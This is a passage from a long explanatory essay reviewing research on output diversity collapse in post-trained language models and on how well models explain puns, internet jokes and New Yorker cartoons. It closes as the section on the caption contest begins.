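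The probabilities might still be useful if they were accurate. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose between A and B, with a 70% chance of A. It chose A in all 200 attempts. When they asked for the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. Across five such tasks, the model's choices put about half of the probability in the wrong place (an error of 0.43 to 0.52, depending on the prompt), while its descriptions had an error of 0.03.

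These tasks make describing a distribution look easier than it usually is, because the prompt already stated the right one. A test with 100 questions from American opinion surveys is more informative, since the model had to estimate how people had answered. GPT-4o's error was 0.46 when it answered as 100 different survey respondents, one at a time, and 0.22 when it estimated the overall distribution in one reply.

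This partly supports Verbalized Sampling, which also has a model describe a distribution and did about equally well on the survey questions. But it means that a model can't reliably follow a prompt to sample five jokes at random. The model writes a list, and may well write a similar one if it gets the same request again. A survey question also has only five possible answers, so a model can describe them all. Nobody has checked whether the probabilities that models attach to jokes mean anything.

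### Making the choice random

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) try to supply the missing randomness by telling the model to write a random string of characters, then use it to choose an answer. To flip a coin, for example, the model can add up the characters' numeric codes and answer "heads" if the sum is even.

A model's characters are not truly random, but adding up their codes cancels much of the bias. If each character has an even code 70% of the time, independently of the others, the sum of two codes is even 58% of the time, and the sum of five is even 50.5% of the time. Misaki and Akiba proved that a related procedure works even when each character partly depends on the ones before it, as long as none is too predictable.

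In their tests, GPT-4o's error on a coin with a 30% chance of heads fell by 92%. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, was about as accurate as a real random number generator. Jang and colleagues had concluded that step-by-step procedures can't solve the problem, because the random number a model generates along the way is biased too. GPT-4o gave 42 in response to 78% of their requests for a number from 1 to 100. The length of the string may explain the difference between the two results, since many slightly biased characters contain much more randomness than one badly biased number.

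For open-ended requests, the model uses the string to pick from a list of ideas or to fill in the parts of a template. It could choose a joke's topic, characters and form this way. Misaki and Akiba had DeepSeek-R1 answer each prompt in a set from NoveltyBench eight times. With this method, an average of 6.2 of the eight answers were distinct, compared with 4.7 when the prompt only asked for a diverse answer and 5.6 when they raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1. Sakana AI writes on its *String Seed of Thought* page that the method beat the others in all six categories of prompts, but the paper's figures show it tied for first in two of them.

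The method produces one answer per request, so it would suit separate requests like those in the 2023 test of ChatGPT. But models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often can't do the arithmetic. Larger ones sometimes take a shortcut, such as using only the first character, which brings the bias back. Misaki and Akiba also didn't compare the method with asking for a list.

Geng and colleagues use a random number generator, rather than the model, to make the choices that shape an answer. The model first names the decisions to be made, such as the setting of a story. It then lists options for each decision, and the generator picks one before the model moves on to the next. Each pick affects the later options, so a story set in ancient Rome may get a gladiator who would not have come up otherwise.

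With Claude Opus 4.8 and open-ended chat requests, about 55 answers from this method were as varied as 256 answers from lists. About 12 matched the variety of 256 from Verbalized Sampling, and about 7 matched 256 from random strings, which in this test came from outside the model. When Claude picked from its own options instead of using an external random draw, it favored those in the middle of the list, and the variety score fell by half, from 10.6 to 5.3.

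### Causes besides raters' taste

The success of these remedies doesn't confirm that typicality bias caused the repetition. Asking for a list makes a model's answers more varied regardless of why they were similar, because the model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context. Jang and colleagues found the same trouble making random choices in Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose developer describes it as having had supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. Its average error was 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base model. The model may have picked up the tendency indirectly from the example answers, as in Klypa and Cherednichenko's experiment, but human ratings can't have shaped it directly. Zhang and colleagues' own test across training stages also showed variety falling after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference tuning.

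If tuning only raised the base model's probabilities to a power, a high enough temperature would largely undo it. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, explain why this fails in practice. In the 14 models they studied, a few acceptable tokens typically get most of the probability. The other acceptable tokens are far down the list, mixed in with wrong ones, so a higher temperature makes both more likely. The errors accumulate, so if each of a joke's 20 tokens has a 10% chance of being wrong, only 12% of the jokes have no wrong tokens. The top of the list can be so narrow that when the researchers asked GPT-5.5 for a random city, it kept naming Valparaíso in Chile.

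Changing the model itself can restore variety that prompting does not. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), researchers replaced some layers of tuned models with the corresponding layers from before post-training. They gave both the tuned and the altered models the same Verbalized Sampling prompt, using questions with many correct answers. In all three model families they tried, the altered models gave more varied answers and remained highly accurate.

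## The Olmo 3 checkpoints: at which training stage variety is lost

To find out when a model starts repeating itself, researchers need copies of it, called checkpoints, from before and after each stage of training. OpenAI never released such checkpoints for ChatGPT, but the Allen Institute for AI released them for its open model Olmo 3, along with the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 of these checkpoints on 15 tasks.

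The tasks included summarizing news articles, solving math problems, writing code, discussing contested values and writing stories, but not writing jokes. Story writing is the closest to joke writing because it also has many good answers. Most tasks had 500 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers collected 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6 and calculated the average distance in meaning between pairs of answers.

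### Three training routes

All 13 checkpoints come from the same base model, which has 7 billion parameters. The institute trained it further along three routes.

The Think route produces a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO came next, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The Instruct route produces a model that answers directly. It has the same three stages, but its SFT examples came from more sources, including three versions of GPT. RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

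The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

The Instruct row is easy to misread because the institute started that route's SFT from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. By then, the Think model had only 38% of the original diversity left. SFT on the broader examples raised this to 62%, and DPO then cut it to 39%. SFT therefore raised diversity in the Instruct model, although it had lowered it in the Think model.

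This suggests that the examples matter more than the method, but the two rounds of SFT differed in other ways. The Instruct examples contained no reasoning, for instance, and a model that has already lost most of its variety has more room to regain some. Karouzos and colleagues did not themselves vary the data.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote stories with less varied topics. In other experiments, models that fit their SFT data more closely gave less varied answers. Larger models fit the data better, which may be why diversity after tuning fell with size in the two model families they checked, even though it rose with size in the base models.

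The loss of diversity also varied widely between tasks, which the averages in the table don't show. Most of the diversity the Instruct model lost at DPO was in summarization and in predicting what code does. In story writing, the task most like joke writing, most of the loss in both models came before preference tuning began. The Instruct model lost 49% of the base model's diversity by the end of SFT, another 9% at DPO and 4% at reinforcement learning. The Think model lost 56%, 6% and 1% at the same stages.

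### Fewer stories, in more varied words

Karouzos and colleagues also report the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct answers in a set. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen answers with nothing in common score 16. Unlike an average distance, the score can distinguish two jokes told five times each from ten different jokes on one theme.

To calculate it, a program makes a table of the similarity between every pair of answers, divides each entry by the number of answers, and finds the table's eigenvalues. These are numbers that add up to 1 and show, roughly, how much of the set each independent theme accounts for. The score is

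Vendi score = e^H, where H = −Σ λ log λ

and the λs are the eigenvalues. If a set has three themes with equal shares, the score is 3. For two jokes told five times each, at a distance of 0.8 from each other, the eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.4 and the score is about 2. Ten different jokes, all equally far apart and with the same average distance of 0.44, score about 4.7.

In story writing, the base model's 16 answers had a Vendi score of 6.9, while the finished Think and Instruct models each scored 2.6. The similarities behind the score reflect tone, setting and style as well as plot, so a score of 2.6 doesn't mean that the tuned models had two or three plots. The average distance is based on the same similarities, so the Vendi score doesn't independently confirm it.

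GPT-4.1-mini, as the judge, preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in 97.3% of comparisons. The base model is easy to beat, because it hasn't been trained to follow requests. The RL-Zero models kept almost all of the base model's diversity in stories, but won only about half of their comparisons with it. The judge saw only one pair of stories at a time, so it couldn't penalize a model for repeating a story.

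Some of the lost variety may have been worth losing. On six tasks where a program can check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among the correct answers only. On one programming test, less than 10% of the drop remained, so nearly all of the lost variety had come from wrong answers. On a test of following instructions about format, 83% of the drop remained. Nobody can sort stories or jokes into correct and incorrect ones, so it is unclear how many good stories were lost in the fall from 6.9 to 2.6.

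The Think model's stories were more alike in meaning than the base model's, but their wording was more varied. A count of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Two stories can share few words and still be nearly the same. For example, one may begin with an old keeper climbing the tower stairs at dusk, and another with a widower who tends the lamp above the bay. The base model may also have scored low on wording because it repeated phrases within its answers, as base models often do at low temperatures.

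Tuned models also seem to adapt less to the kind of writing they are continuing. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compared human and model continuations of professional literary fiction, stories from public platforms and stories written from prompts. The human continuations differed in style across the three kinds, and these differences were more than 90% smaller in the fully tuned models' continuations.

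### How much preference tuning contributes

Tulu 3, another open model family with published checkpoints, provides a second test. Zhang and colleagues asked its 70-billion-parameter models for poems. The diversity score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. SFT therefore removed 54% of the base model's diversity and DPO removed a further 22% of it. But DPO also nearly halved the diversity that remained after SFT, so either stage can be blamed, depending on the baseline.

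Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, cite a study by Liu (not the Liu of *No Single Best Model for Diversity*) in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. Liu's evidence came partly from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the same questions, Olmo 3's Instruct model lost 8% of the base model's diversity at SFT and 48% at DPO, much as Liu found, but the Think model lost 66% at SFT and 13% at DPO. Two versions of a model can therefore lose the most variety at different stages, even on the same task.

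Preference tuning makes models more repetitive, at least when SFT has left them with variety to lose. But the repetition begins before preference tuning, which is not always the main cause. In the tests on stories and poems, the tasks closest to jokes, SFT reduced variety more than preference tuning did.

We don't know how far this applies to ChatGPT's 25 jokes, because OpenAI used RLHF rather than DPO, and its SFT examples may have been broader or narrower than Olmo's. Olmo 3 also may not be typical. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026), a study of 1.1 million poems by 16 open models, the two Olmo models reused words from poem to poem less than any of the others.

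### Why the penalty may not protect variety

RLHF and DPO both discourage a model from moving far from its starting point, with a penalty that measures distance by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) proved that under common settings this penalty does not protect the model's variety.

In the formula behind the typicality-bias argument, a perfectly tuned model's probability for an answer is proportional to p × e^(score/β), where p is the base model's probability and β is the strength of the penalty. If two jokes have the same score, β does not affect their relative probability, so a joke that the base model tells 100 times as often as the other will still be 100 times as likely after tuning.

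If the scores differ, a weak penalty magnifies the difference. If two equally familiar jokes score 1.0 and 0.9, the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.01. With the smaller β, a model that almost never tells the slightly weaker joke is the best solution to the training objective, so better optimization would not restore variety.

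Another version of the penalty averages the difference between the models over the base model's answers instead of the tuned model's. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that this version does not reliably preserve more variety in reinforcement learning, although many researchers expect it to. When the penalty is weak and the answers have equal scores, both versions tend to concentrate probability on fewer answers.

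*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximizing the average score, which the penalty only counteracts. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no such penalty, yet it reduced diversity only slightly on average. This need not contradict the paper, because the training rewarded checkable tasks and gave the models no particular reason to write one story rather than another. On grade-school math problems, the Instruct model lost another 37% of the base model's diversity during reinforcement learning, while RL-Zero kept 95% of it but solved fewer problems.

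### The lighthouse keeper

A formula can explain why a model settles on a few answers, but not why those particular ones. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) looked for the origin of one stock story. They asked four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, for a story 5,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. About half had a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

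People rarely write about Elias. The name is about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. To see where Olmo 3 had picked it up, Hamilton and Mimno searched the model's training data:

| Text | "Elias" per million words |
|---|---|
| Stories written by the four models | 2,428 |
| Stories in the post-training data | 52.7 |
| Fiction in the pretraining data | 4.0 |
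| Contemporary novels | 2.7 |

The post-training data is therefore the most likely source, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues trace the pattern to it, but it explains only part of the pattern. Of the 78,958 stories in that data, 3,053, or about 4%, contain any of the 11 words. The share is 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% among the preferred answers in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. None of these comes close to 88.3%, so a model that reproduced the mix of stories in this data would not write about lighthouses half the time.

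Typicality bias also doesn't easily explain this result, because it should favor whatever was already likely under the base model, though a name that is rare overall could still be likely for a lighthouse keeper. Hamilton and Mimno suggest another explanation, which they have not tested. Many of the other stories in the data are fan fiction or contain adult content. If training also teaches the model to avoid copyrighted characters and sex, bland stories about lighthouses may be among the few it hasn't learned to avoid.

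Jentzsch and Kersting found all 25 of ChatGPT's most frequent jokes on the internet in the same words, so how often the jokes appear in the training data may explain more of the repetition in this case.

Testing whether the 3,053 stories are responsible would require retraining the model without them. Even if Elias disappeared, the model might overuse another name instead. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave models a list of stock names to avoid, the models stopped using those names but began to overuse new ones.

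### Changing the prompt or the training

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning after training. Zhang and colleagues, however, seem to have addressed much of it by changing only the prompt. When they asked the Tulu 3 models for several poems, each with a probability, the diversity score stayed near 30% through every stage of post-training. After DPO, this was about two thirds of the base model's score, while a plain request kept 24% of it.

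The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Karouzos and colleagues never asked a model for a list or a distribution. They tested whether the Think model's reasoning caused its repetition by starting each answer with an empty reasoning section, which made the model reply without reasoning first. The average distance between its stories rose only from 0.20 to 0.25, far below the base model's 0.54.

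They also write that removing the reasoning did not restore diversity on any task, but their results for summaries of Reddit posts contradict this. The average distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse. The model judge preferred them to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%. The experiment shows that removing the reasoning is a poor remedy, but it does not show what other prompts can do.

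Prompts can only bring out alternatives that the model still has. The poems Matthews and Hamilton collected suggest that models keep many of them. Each model rhymed thousands of different words, but the most common 1% of its rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all its rhymes. In a much smaller set of published human poems, the most common 1% made up 12%.

Even so, Springer and colleagues could not fully restore the base model's variety by asking tuned models to brainstorm ideas before writing a story, or to write several different stories in one reply. The second method did increase variety.

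Training can also weaken a model's response to such requests. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favor one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. As training went on, the models became worse at taking the other side even when told to, mostly because they could no longer tell which of two answers expressed it. They rarely refused. This training was deliberately one-sided, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary assistants.

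Several remedies proposed in 2026 change the training instead. Springer and colleagues' method begins during pretraining, when the model learns to write short tags, such as topic and location, before each passage. The SFT examples also include tags, but SFT does not adjust how the model chooses them, so its choices stay as varied as they were in pretraining. When a user asks for a story, the model picks tags, then writes a story to match. For a joke, the tags might be a dentist and a train station.

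In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between the base model and ordinary SFT, with almost no change in accuracy on standard tests. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers skipped the tags in pretraining and added them only during SFT. They didn't follow SFT with preference tuning, which might narrow the choice of tags again.

Other proposals change the goal of reinforcement learning. MARA, a method from GX-Chen and colleagues, trains the model toward a target in which several different good answers are likely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each answer's score by the model's current probability of giving that answer. A good joke that the model rarely tells then gets a higher score than an equally good one that it tells often, until the two are equally likely.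 Dierking and colleagues let the developer decide how often each point of view should appear, and train the model to score well while staying close to those proportions.

The simplest option may be SFT on enough answers written by people. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two answers to the same question match. Before fine-tuning, three of their four small models repeated survey answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real respondents did. After fine-tuning on enough real answers, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models' solutions were initially more varied than people's, and SFT brought their variety closer to the human level.

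They also proved that a model that predicts human answers nearly perfectly can't be much more repetitive than people. The same measure would work for jokes, but nobody has measured how often two people tell the same one.

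## Explaining 600 jokes: what explanations show about understanding

A model that keeps telling the same few jokes may still understand them, and one way to find out is to ask it why they are funny. In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, and cited its joke explanations as a sign of deep language understanding. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, wrote that it could explain new jokes not found on the web. They showed it explaining a joke about a whale, after a prompt with two worked examples. They did not report how many jokes they tried or how many explanations were wrong.

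PaLM's explanations of jokes helped change Geoffrey Hinton's view of AI. For about 50 years, he had thought that the way to improve AI was to make it more like the brain. In Amanpour and Company's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), a television interview he gave soon after leaving Google, he said he had come to suspect that these systems learn better than the brain does. He gave three reasons, and jokes were the first. He had been using them as a "litmus test" of whether a system understood what was going on, and PaLM's correct explanations shocked him. His other reasons were that chatbots hold far more knowledge than any person, despite having about a hundredth as many connections as the brain, and that copies of a model can quickly share what they learn. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* reports that he repeated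 the point about PaLM at a University of Toronto seminar, where he also called AI terrible at telling jokes.

The psychologist Elson (2025), in *Do ChatGPT and Co. understand humor?*, argues the opposite, that language models reproduce patterns people find funny but understand nothing about what they produce. He writes that they can usually explain simple puns but regularly fail when a joke depends on world knowledge or ambiguity. Elson offers no data, but other researchers have tested how well models explain different kinds of joke.

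### Puns, internet jokes and the news

The largest of these tests comes from the same three researchers who described lazy pun generation. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, collected 150 jokes of each of four types:

| Type | Example | What an explanation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pun on one word | "Croaked", meaning spoke hoarsely or died | Both meanings |
| Pun on similar sounds | Someone who swallowed food coloring has "dyed a little inside" | That "dyed" sounds like "died" |
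| Internet joke | A book club that has been stuck on one book for years is a church | Common knowledge about churches |
| Topical joke | People at Stan Lee's funeral should stay after the ceremony ends | That Lee was linked to Marvel, whose films have scenes after the credits |

The puns came from a 2017 research collection, and the other jokes were among the highest rated on Reddit's joke forum between 2008 and 2019. All eight models had training data up to at least 2023, later than the news behind the topical jokes. One of the researchers wrote a reference explanation for every joke, and three students checked these explanations. Each model then explained every joke in about 100 words, which produced 4,800 explanations.

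Each explanation received two scores from 0 to 5, one for accuracy and one for completeness. False statements lowered the first, and omissions lowered the second. An explanation that correctly named the punning word but didn't give its two meanings, for example, might score 5 for accuracy and 2 for completeness. Loakman and colleagues counted an explanation as good if it scored at least 4 on both. One of them scored all 4,800 explanations in about 40 hours. Two students rescored 320 of them, and about 80% of the verdicts matched.

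No model reliably explained every type of joke. Nearly all the models did best on puns on one word. Puns on similar sounds were harder, and the Reddit jokes were harder still. GPT-4o did best overall and was the only model with a fairly high success rate on sound puns. Most models lost more points for leaving things out than for getting things wrong.

The researchers also estimated how the type of joke and the size of the model affect the odds of a good explanation, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds were about 1.8 times as high for puns on one word as for puns on similar sounds, which were apparently the baseline. Compared with that baseline, the odds were 0.60 times as high for internet jokes and 0.56 times as high for topical ones. Model size mattered more than joke type, with the larger models having about 5.5 times the odds of the smaller ones. At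 that ratio, if a small model explained 40% of a set of jokes well, a large one would explain nearly 80% well.

Loakman and colleagues conclude that topical jokes are the hardest type, but their estimates for topical and non-topical Reddit jokes are so close that the difference could be due to chance. The non-topical jokes need only common knowledge and were almost as hard, so a lack of news knowledge can't be the main reason models did worse on Reddit jokes than on puns. That lack matters more for small models, which fell furthest behind large ones on the topical jokes.

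One topical joke shows how a missing fact can spoil an explanation. In 2018 teenagers dared one another to eat Tide Pods, capsules of laundry detergent. The joke suggests that Tide could afford a Super Bowl advertisement because it had entered the teenage snack market. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the larger Llama model all recognized the reference. GPT-4o Mini instead attributed an increase in Tide's sales to teenagers being messy eaters. This is coherent, since messy eaters need more detergent, but it misses that the teenagers were eating the detergent. The smaller Gemini and Llama models explained the humor as absurdity and did not mention the challenge.

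GPT-4o Mini made up a reason here, much as ChatGPT did for the joke without a pun in Jentzsch and Kersting's test. A person who had never heard of the challenge might have guessed the same thing, so the mistake is poor evidence about the model's ability to reason about people. It is also unclear whether the model didn't know about the challenge or knew about it but didn't connect it to the joke, because the researchers did not ask about the challenge separately.

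The successes are also hard to interpret. Loakman and colleagues think the models had probably seen most of the jokes in training. They rarely found published explanations for the sample of jokes they checked, but the models could still have memorized explanations for other jokes, and the puns had been in a public research collection for years.

### Puns with the double meaning removed

Altering a joke can reveal whether a model relies on the sentence it was given or on a joke it remembers. Consider this pair:

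- The orchestra fired its triangle player for cutting corners.
- The orchestra fired its triangle player for careless work.

"Cutting corners" means working carelessly, but it also brings to mind the corners of the triangle. The second sentence gives the same reason for the firing without the pun. If the first sentence were a famous joke and a model had memorized its explanation, the model would explain that sentence perfectly. But it might give the same explanation for the similar-looking second sentence, and refer to corners that the sentence never mentions. A model that worked out the meaning from the words would find a pun only in the first. Changing the instrument would also remove the pun, because a flute player who cuts corners is merely careless.

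A test that uses only real puns can't distinguish these two models. It would also give full marks to a model that labels every sentence a pun. That model would score zero if it had to judge both sentences correctly to earn a point.

Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, used this idea on 200 puns. They replaced the punning word of each in four ways, which gave 800 ruined puns, and added 100 unrelated sentences as a check. In one of the originals, long fairy tales have a tendency to "dragon", which sounds like "drag on". The models had to say whether each sentence contained a pun and, if so, name the two words that created it. DeepSeek-R1 also had to give their meanings. The table shows how often three of the seven models judged correctly whether there was a pun:

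| Version | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pun ("dragon") | 92.8% | 90.5% | 99.8% |
| Synonym of the hidden word ("prolong") | 58.7% | 51.5% | 35.3% |
| Random word ("tick") | 57.5% | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Synonym of the punning word ("wyvern") | 37.3% | 35.2% | 25.5% |
| Similar sound ("brag gone") | 32.5% | 23.3% | 10.5% |
| Unrelated sentence | 99.0% | 94.0% | 84.7% |

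DeepSeek-R1 identified nearly all of the real puns, but it also found a pun in most of the ruined ones. GPT-4o was the most accurate overall, but it still found a pun in just over half of those. The models rejected most of the unrelated sentences, so they weren't just labeling every sentence a pun.

Some of the explanations suggest that the models were restoring the original joke. The researchers changed the ending of a line about German sausage jokes from "just the wurst" to "just the sausage". GPT-4o still reported a pun and gave "the wurst" as the pun's second word, although "wurst" no longer appeared in the sentence. It justified the pun by claiming that "the sausage" can mean the main part or essence of something. In other cases a model invented a new pun. One explanation of the "wyvern" sentence treated "wyvern" as a play on "wizen", which means to shrivel. The two words don't sound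 alike, and nothing else in the sentence suggests shriveling.

Five native English speakers examined 80 wrong answers from each of the three models in the table. In 66 of GPT-4o's 80, the rest of the sentence did not support one of the meanings the model had proposed. In 50, the two words were not similar enough in sound or spelling to make a pun. GPT-4o attached the wrong meaning to a word in only 9.

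People might also accept some of the ruined puns. Someone who reads that fairy tales have a tendency to "brag gone" could hear "drag on" and conclude that the writer was attempting a pun, but a yes-or-no question doesn't let them say so. Zangari and Marcuzzo did not measure how often people would say yes. They suspect that models tend to accept the suggestion that there is a pun. The sentences with random words provide stronger evidence, because "tick" has no obvious link to "drag on". GPT-4o found a pun in 42.5% of them.

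Memory alone doesn't explain the models' successes either. Zangari and Marcuzzo collected 128 other puns, including some they wrote themselves, and rewrote each one to remove the pun. GPT-4o did about as well on this set as on the standard collection. Llama and DeepSeek-R1 did somewhat worse, mainly because they labeled too many of the rewritten sentences as puns. The models can evidently recognize puns outside the usual test sets, but they too often mistake sentences that resemble puns for real ones.

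Asking a model to support its answer helps it recognize when a text is not a pun. When GPT-4o received a definition and examples but only had to answer yes or no, it judged 23% of the ruined puns correctly. When it also had to name the two words, this rose to 47%, while its accuracy on real puns fell from 97% to 93%. In *I See What You Did There* (2026), which tested puns that combine words and pictures, models were also better at rejecting non-puns when they had to explain the supposed pun.

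### What the shark is carrying

Explaining a cartoon is a different task, because the joke may depend on how a character sees the scene. In *The New Yorker*'s caption contest, readers write captions for a cartoon. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) reports that people preferred human explanations of the captions to GPT-4's in more than two thirds of comparisons. For *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025), Narad, Suresh and colleagues built a test called HumorBench from about 300 captioned cartoons. Most of the captions had reached the contest's final three or came from a cartoon library. Models read a description of each cartoon instead of seeing it.

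For each cartoon, the researchers listed one to three points that a correct explanation must include. In one cartoon, a politician speaking to woodland animals says, "As a weasel, I need your vote." An explanation has to mention that people call politicians weasels and that the word has two meanings here. GPT-4o checked the explanations against 499 such points. It agreed with 92% of 300 human judgments, but it was lenient, accepting the explanation 15% of the time when people judged that a point was missing.

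In mid-2025 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 covered 87.5% of the points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 each covered about 80%. Of the 100 points that models had missed most often, o3 covered 60% and GPT-4o 43%. These scores are low partly because Narad and colleagues chose the points based on what the models had missed. Companies have released much stronger models since then.

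Several of the hard points concern what a character thinks. In one cartoon, a person stands on the back of a shark, which asks another shark for help carrying the groceries. Only 40% of the models stated that the sharks see the person as groceries. In another, a man sits contentedly on a giant egg while one of two women says she doesn't know how to tell him it isn't his. Only 27% of the models made the required point, that the man should know the egg isn't his because humans don't lay eggs.

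These misses may be failures of theory of mind, or the model may have left the point out because it seemed too obvious to mention. The prompt limited explanations to 200 words, and few readers need to be told that humans don't lay eggs. Leaving out what a reader already knows is normally good audience modelling, but on HumorBench it counts as a miss. Narad and colleagues describe several of the hard cartoons as easy for people, but they report no human scores, so we don't know how many people would have stated these points in writing.

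The studies' results also seem to conflict on whether reasoning before answering helps. On HumorBench, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, while DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying architecture but does not reason at length, scored 72.2%. R1-Zero, which learned to reason only on mathematical and scientific problems, did nearly as well as R1. But in Loakman and colleagues' test, the two reasoning models did worse than most of the others. The smaller one came last, behind the Llama model it was built from, which did not have the reasoning training. In *I See What You Did There*, a small vision model did worse with reasoning and a larger one did better.

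Model size may explain some of this, since both clear declines were in models with about 8 billion parameters. The scoring may explain more. The HumorBench judge checks for the required point and ignores anything extra, so a model gains by offering many possible connections, while the other tests penalize false ones. R1-Zero also had an advantage because its answers included its reasoning, giving the judge more text in which to find the point. Narad and colleagues kept only the last 1,000 tokens of each answer, but that is still several times the length they had asked for.

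### Three causes of a bad explanation

One of Loakman and colleagues' internet jokes compares a girlfriend to the square root of −100, because she is a solid 10 but also imaginary. A model could fail to explain it because it lacks the knowledge that mathematicians call such a number imaginary. It could have that knowledge but overlook that "imaginary" also means made up. Or it could get both meanings right and still write that the speaker is praising a woman who seems too beautiful to be real. That explanation would be wrong about what the listener assumes. Someone who hears "my girlfriend" assumes she exists and takes "a solid 10" as a boast, until the last word reveals that there is no girlfriend.

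The first cause, a missing fact about the world, explains the failures on the Tide Pod joke. The second, a missed sound or double meaning, is common in puns. Language models learn mainly from written text, where "dyed" and "died" appear as different words, and Loakman and colleagues found that the models often wrongly described two words as sounding alike. In Thaniserikaran and Harikrishnan's *Phonetic Cues Improve LLM-Based Pun Detection in Short Text* (2026), adding pronunciation information improved detection of sound puns. Models that process speech still have trouble. In *Words at Play* (2026), some matched people on certain spoken-pun tasks but were far behind on others, though the comparison used only three human volunteers.

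Only the third cause, a wrong idea of what the listener assumes, bears directly on theory of mind. Someone who has never heard of Tide Pods, or who misses a pun in a foreign language, can still be excellent at judging what others think. Misjudging what a character in the joke believes, as with the sharks, is also relevant, but it is a different mistake, because a reader may understand how the shark sees the swimmer and still not know whether a particular listener will get the joke.

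Even a correct account of what the listener assumes is limited evidence of theory of mind. To explain the joke about never forgetting a dress, a model has to recognize that people expect the word "face". It can learn this from how often the phrase appears in text, without considering any particular listener. Such patterns would help less if the listener didn't know the phrase and the model had to predict that they would miss the joke. None of these studies tested that, and none counted mistakes about the listener separately.

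The causes are hardest to tell apart when a joke relies on knowledge that only some communities share. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum 2026)* tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Arabic humor, which often depends on a switch between formal and everyday Arabic or on a word from one dialect. The models repeatedly had trouble with sarcasm, these switches, dialect words and cultural references. A model could miss a joke built on an Egyptian expression because it can't interpret the expression, or because it can interpret it but fails to predict that an Egyptian audience would find it out of place in a formal sentence. The study, which its researchers call "a pilot, not a mature benchmark", used only 13 examples from five varieties of Arabic, so it can't show how common either problem is.

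Loakman and colleagues' collection could help to separate the causes of these failures. It includes links to the background of each topical joke and a phonetic transcription of every joke, neither of which they used in their analysis. If a model could explain the Tide Pod joke only after reading about the challenge, it would have failed earlier because it lacked that fact. Needing the transcription to explain a sound pun would point to difficulty with the sound. Researchers could then examine the remaining failures for mistakes about what listeners believe.

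## The New Yorker caption contest: predicting what readers find funny

*The New Yorker*'s caption contest lets researchers test whether a model can predict what people will find funny, because it produces a record of what readers liked. Every week the magazine publishes a cartoon without a caption, and readers submit thousands. Editors choose three finalists, and readers vote for the winner. In many contests, online visitors have also rated the entries as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny, and the average ratings rank all of that week's entries.

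*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, by Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, tests models on three tasks built from 704 of these cartoons. The models match a caption to its cartoon, pick the better of two captions, and explain the joke.

### Matching, picking and explaining

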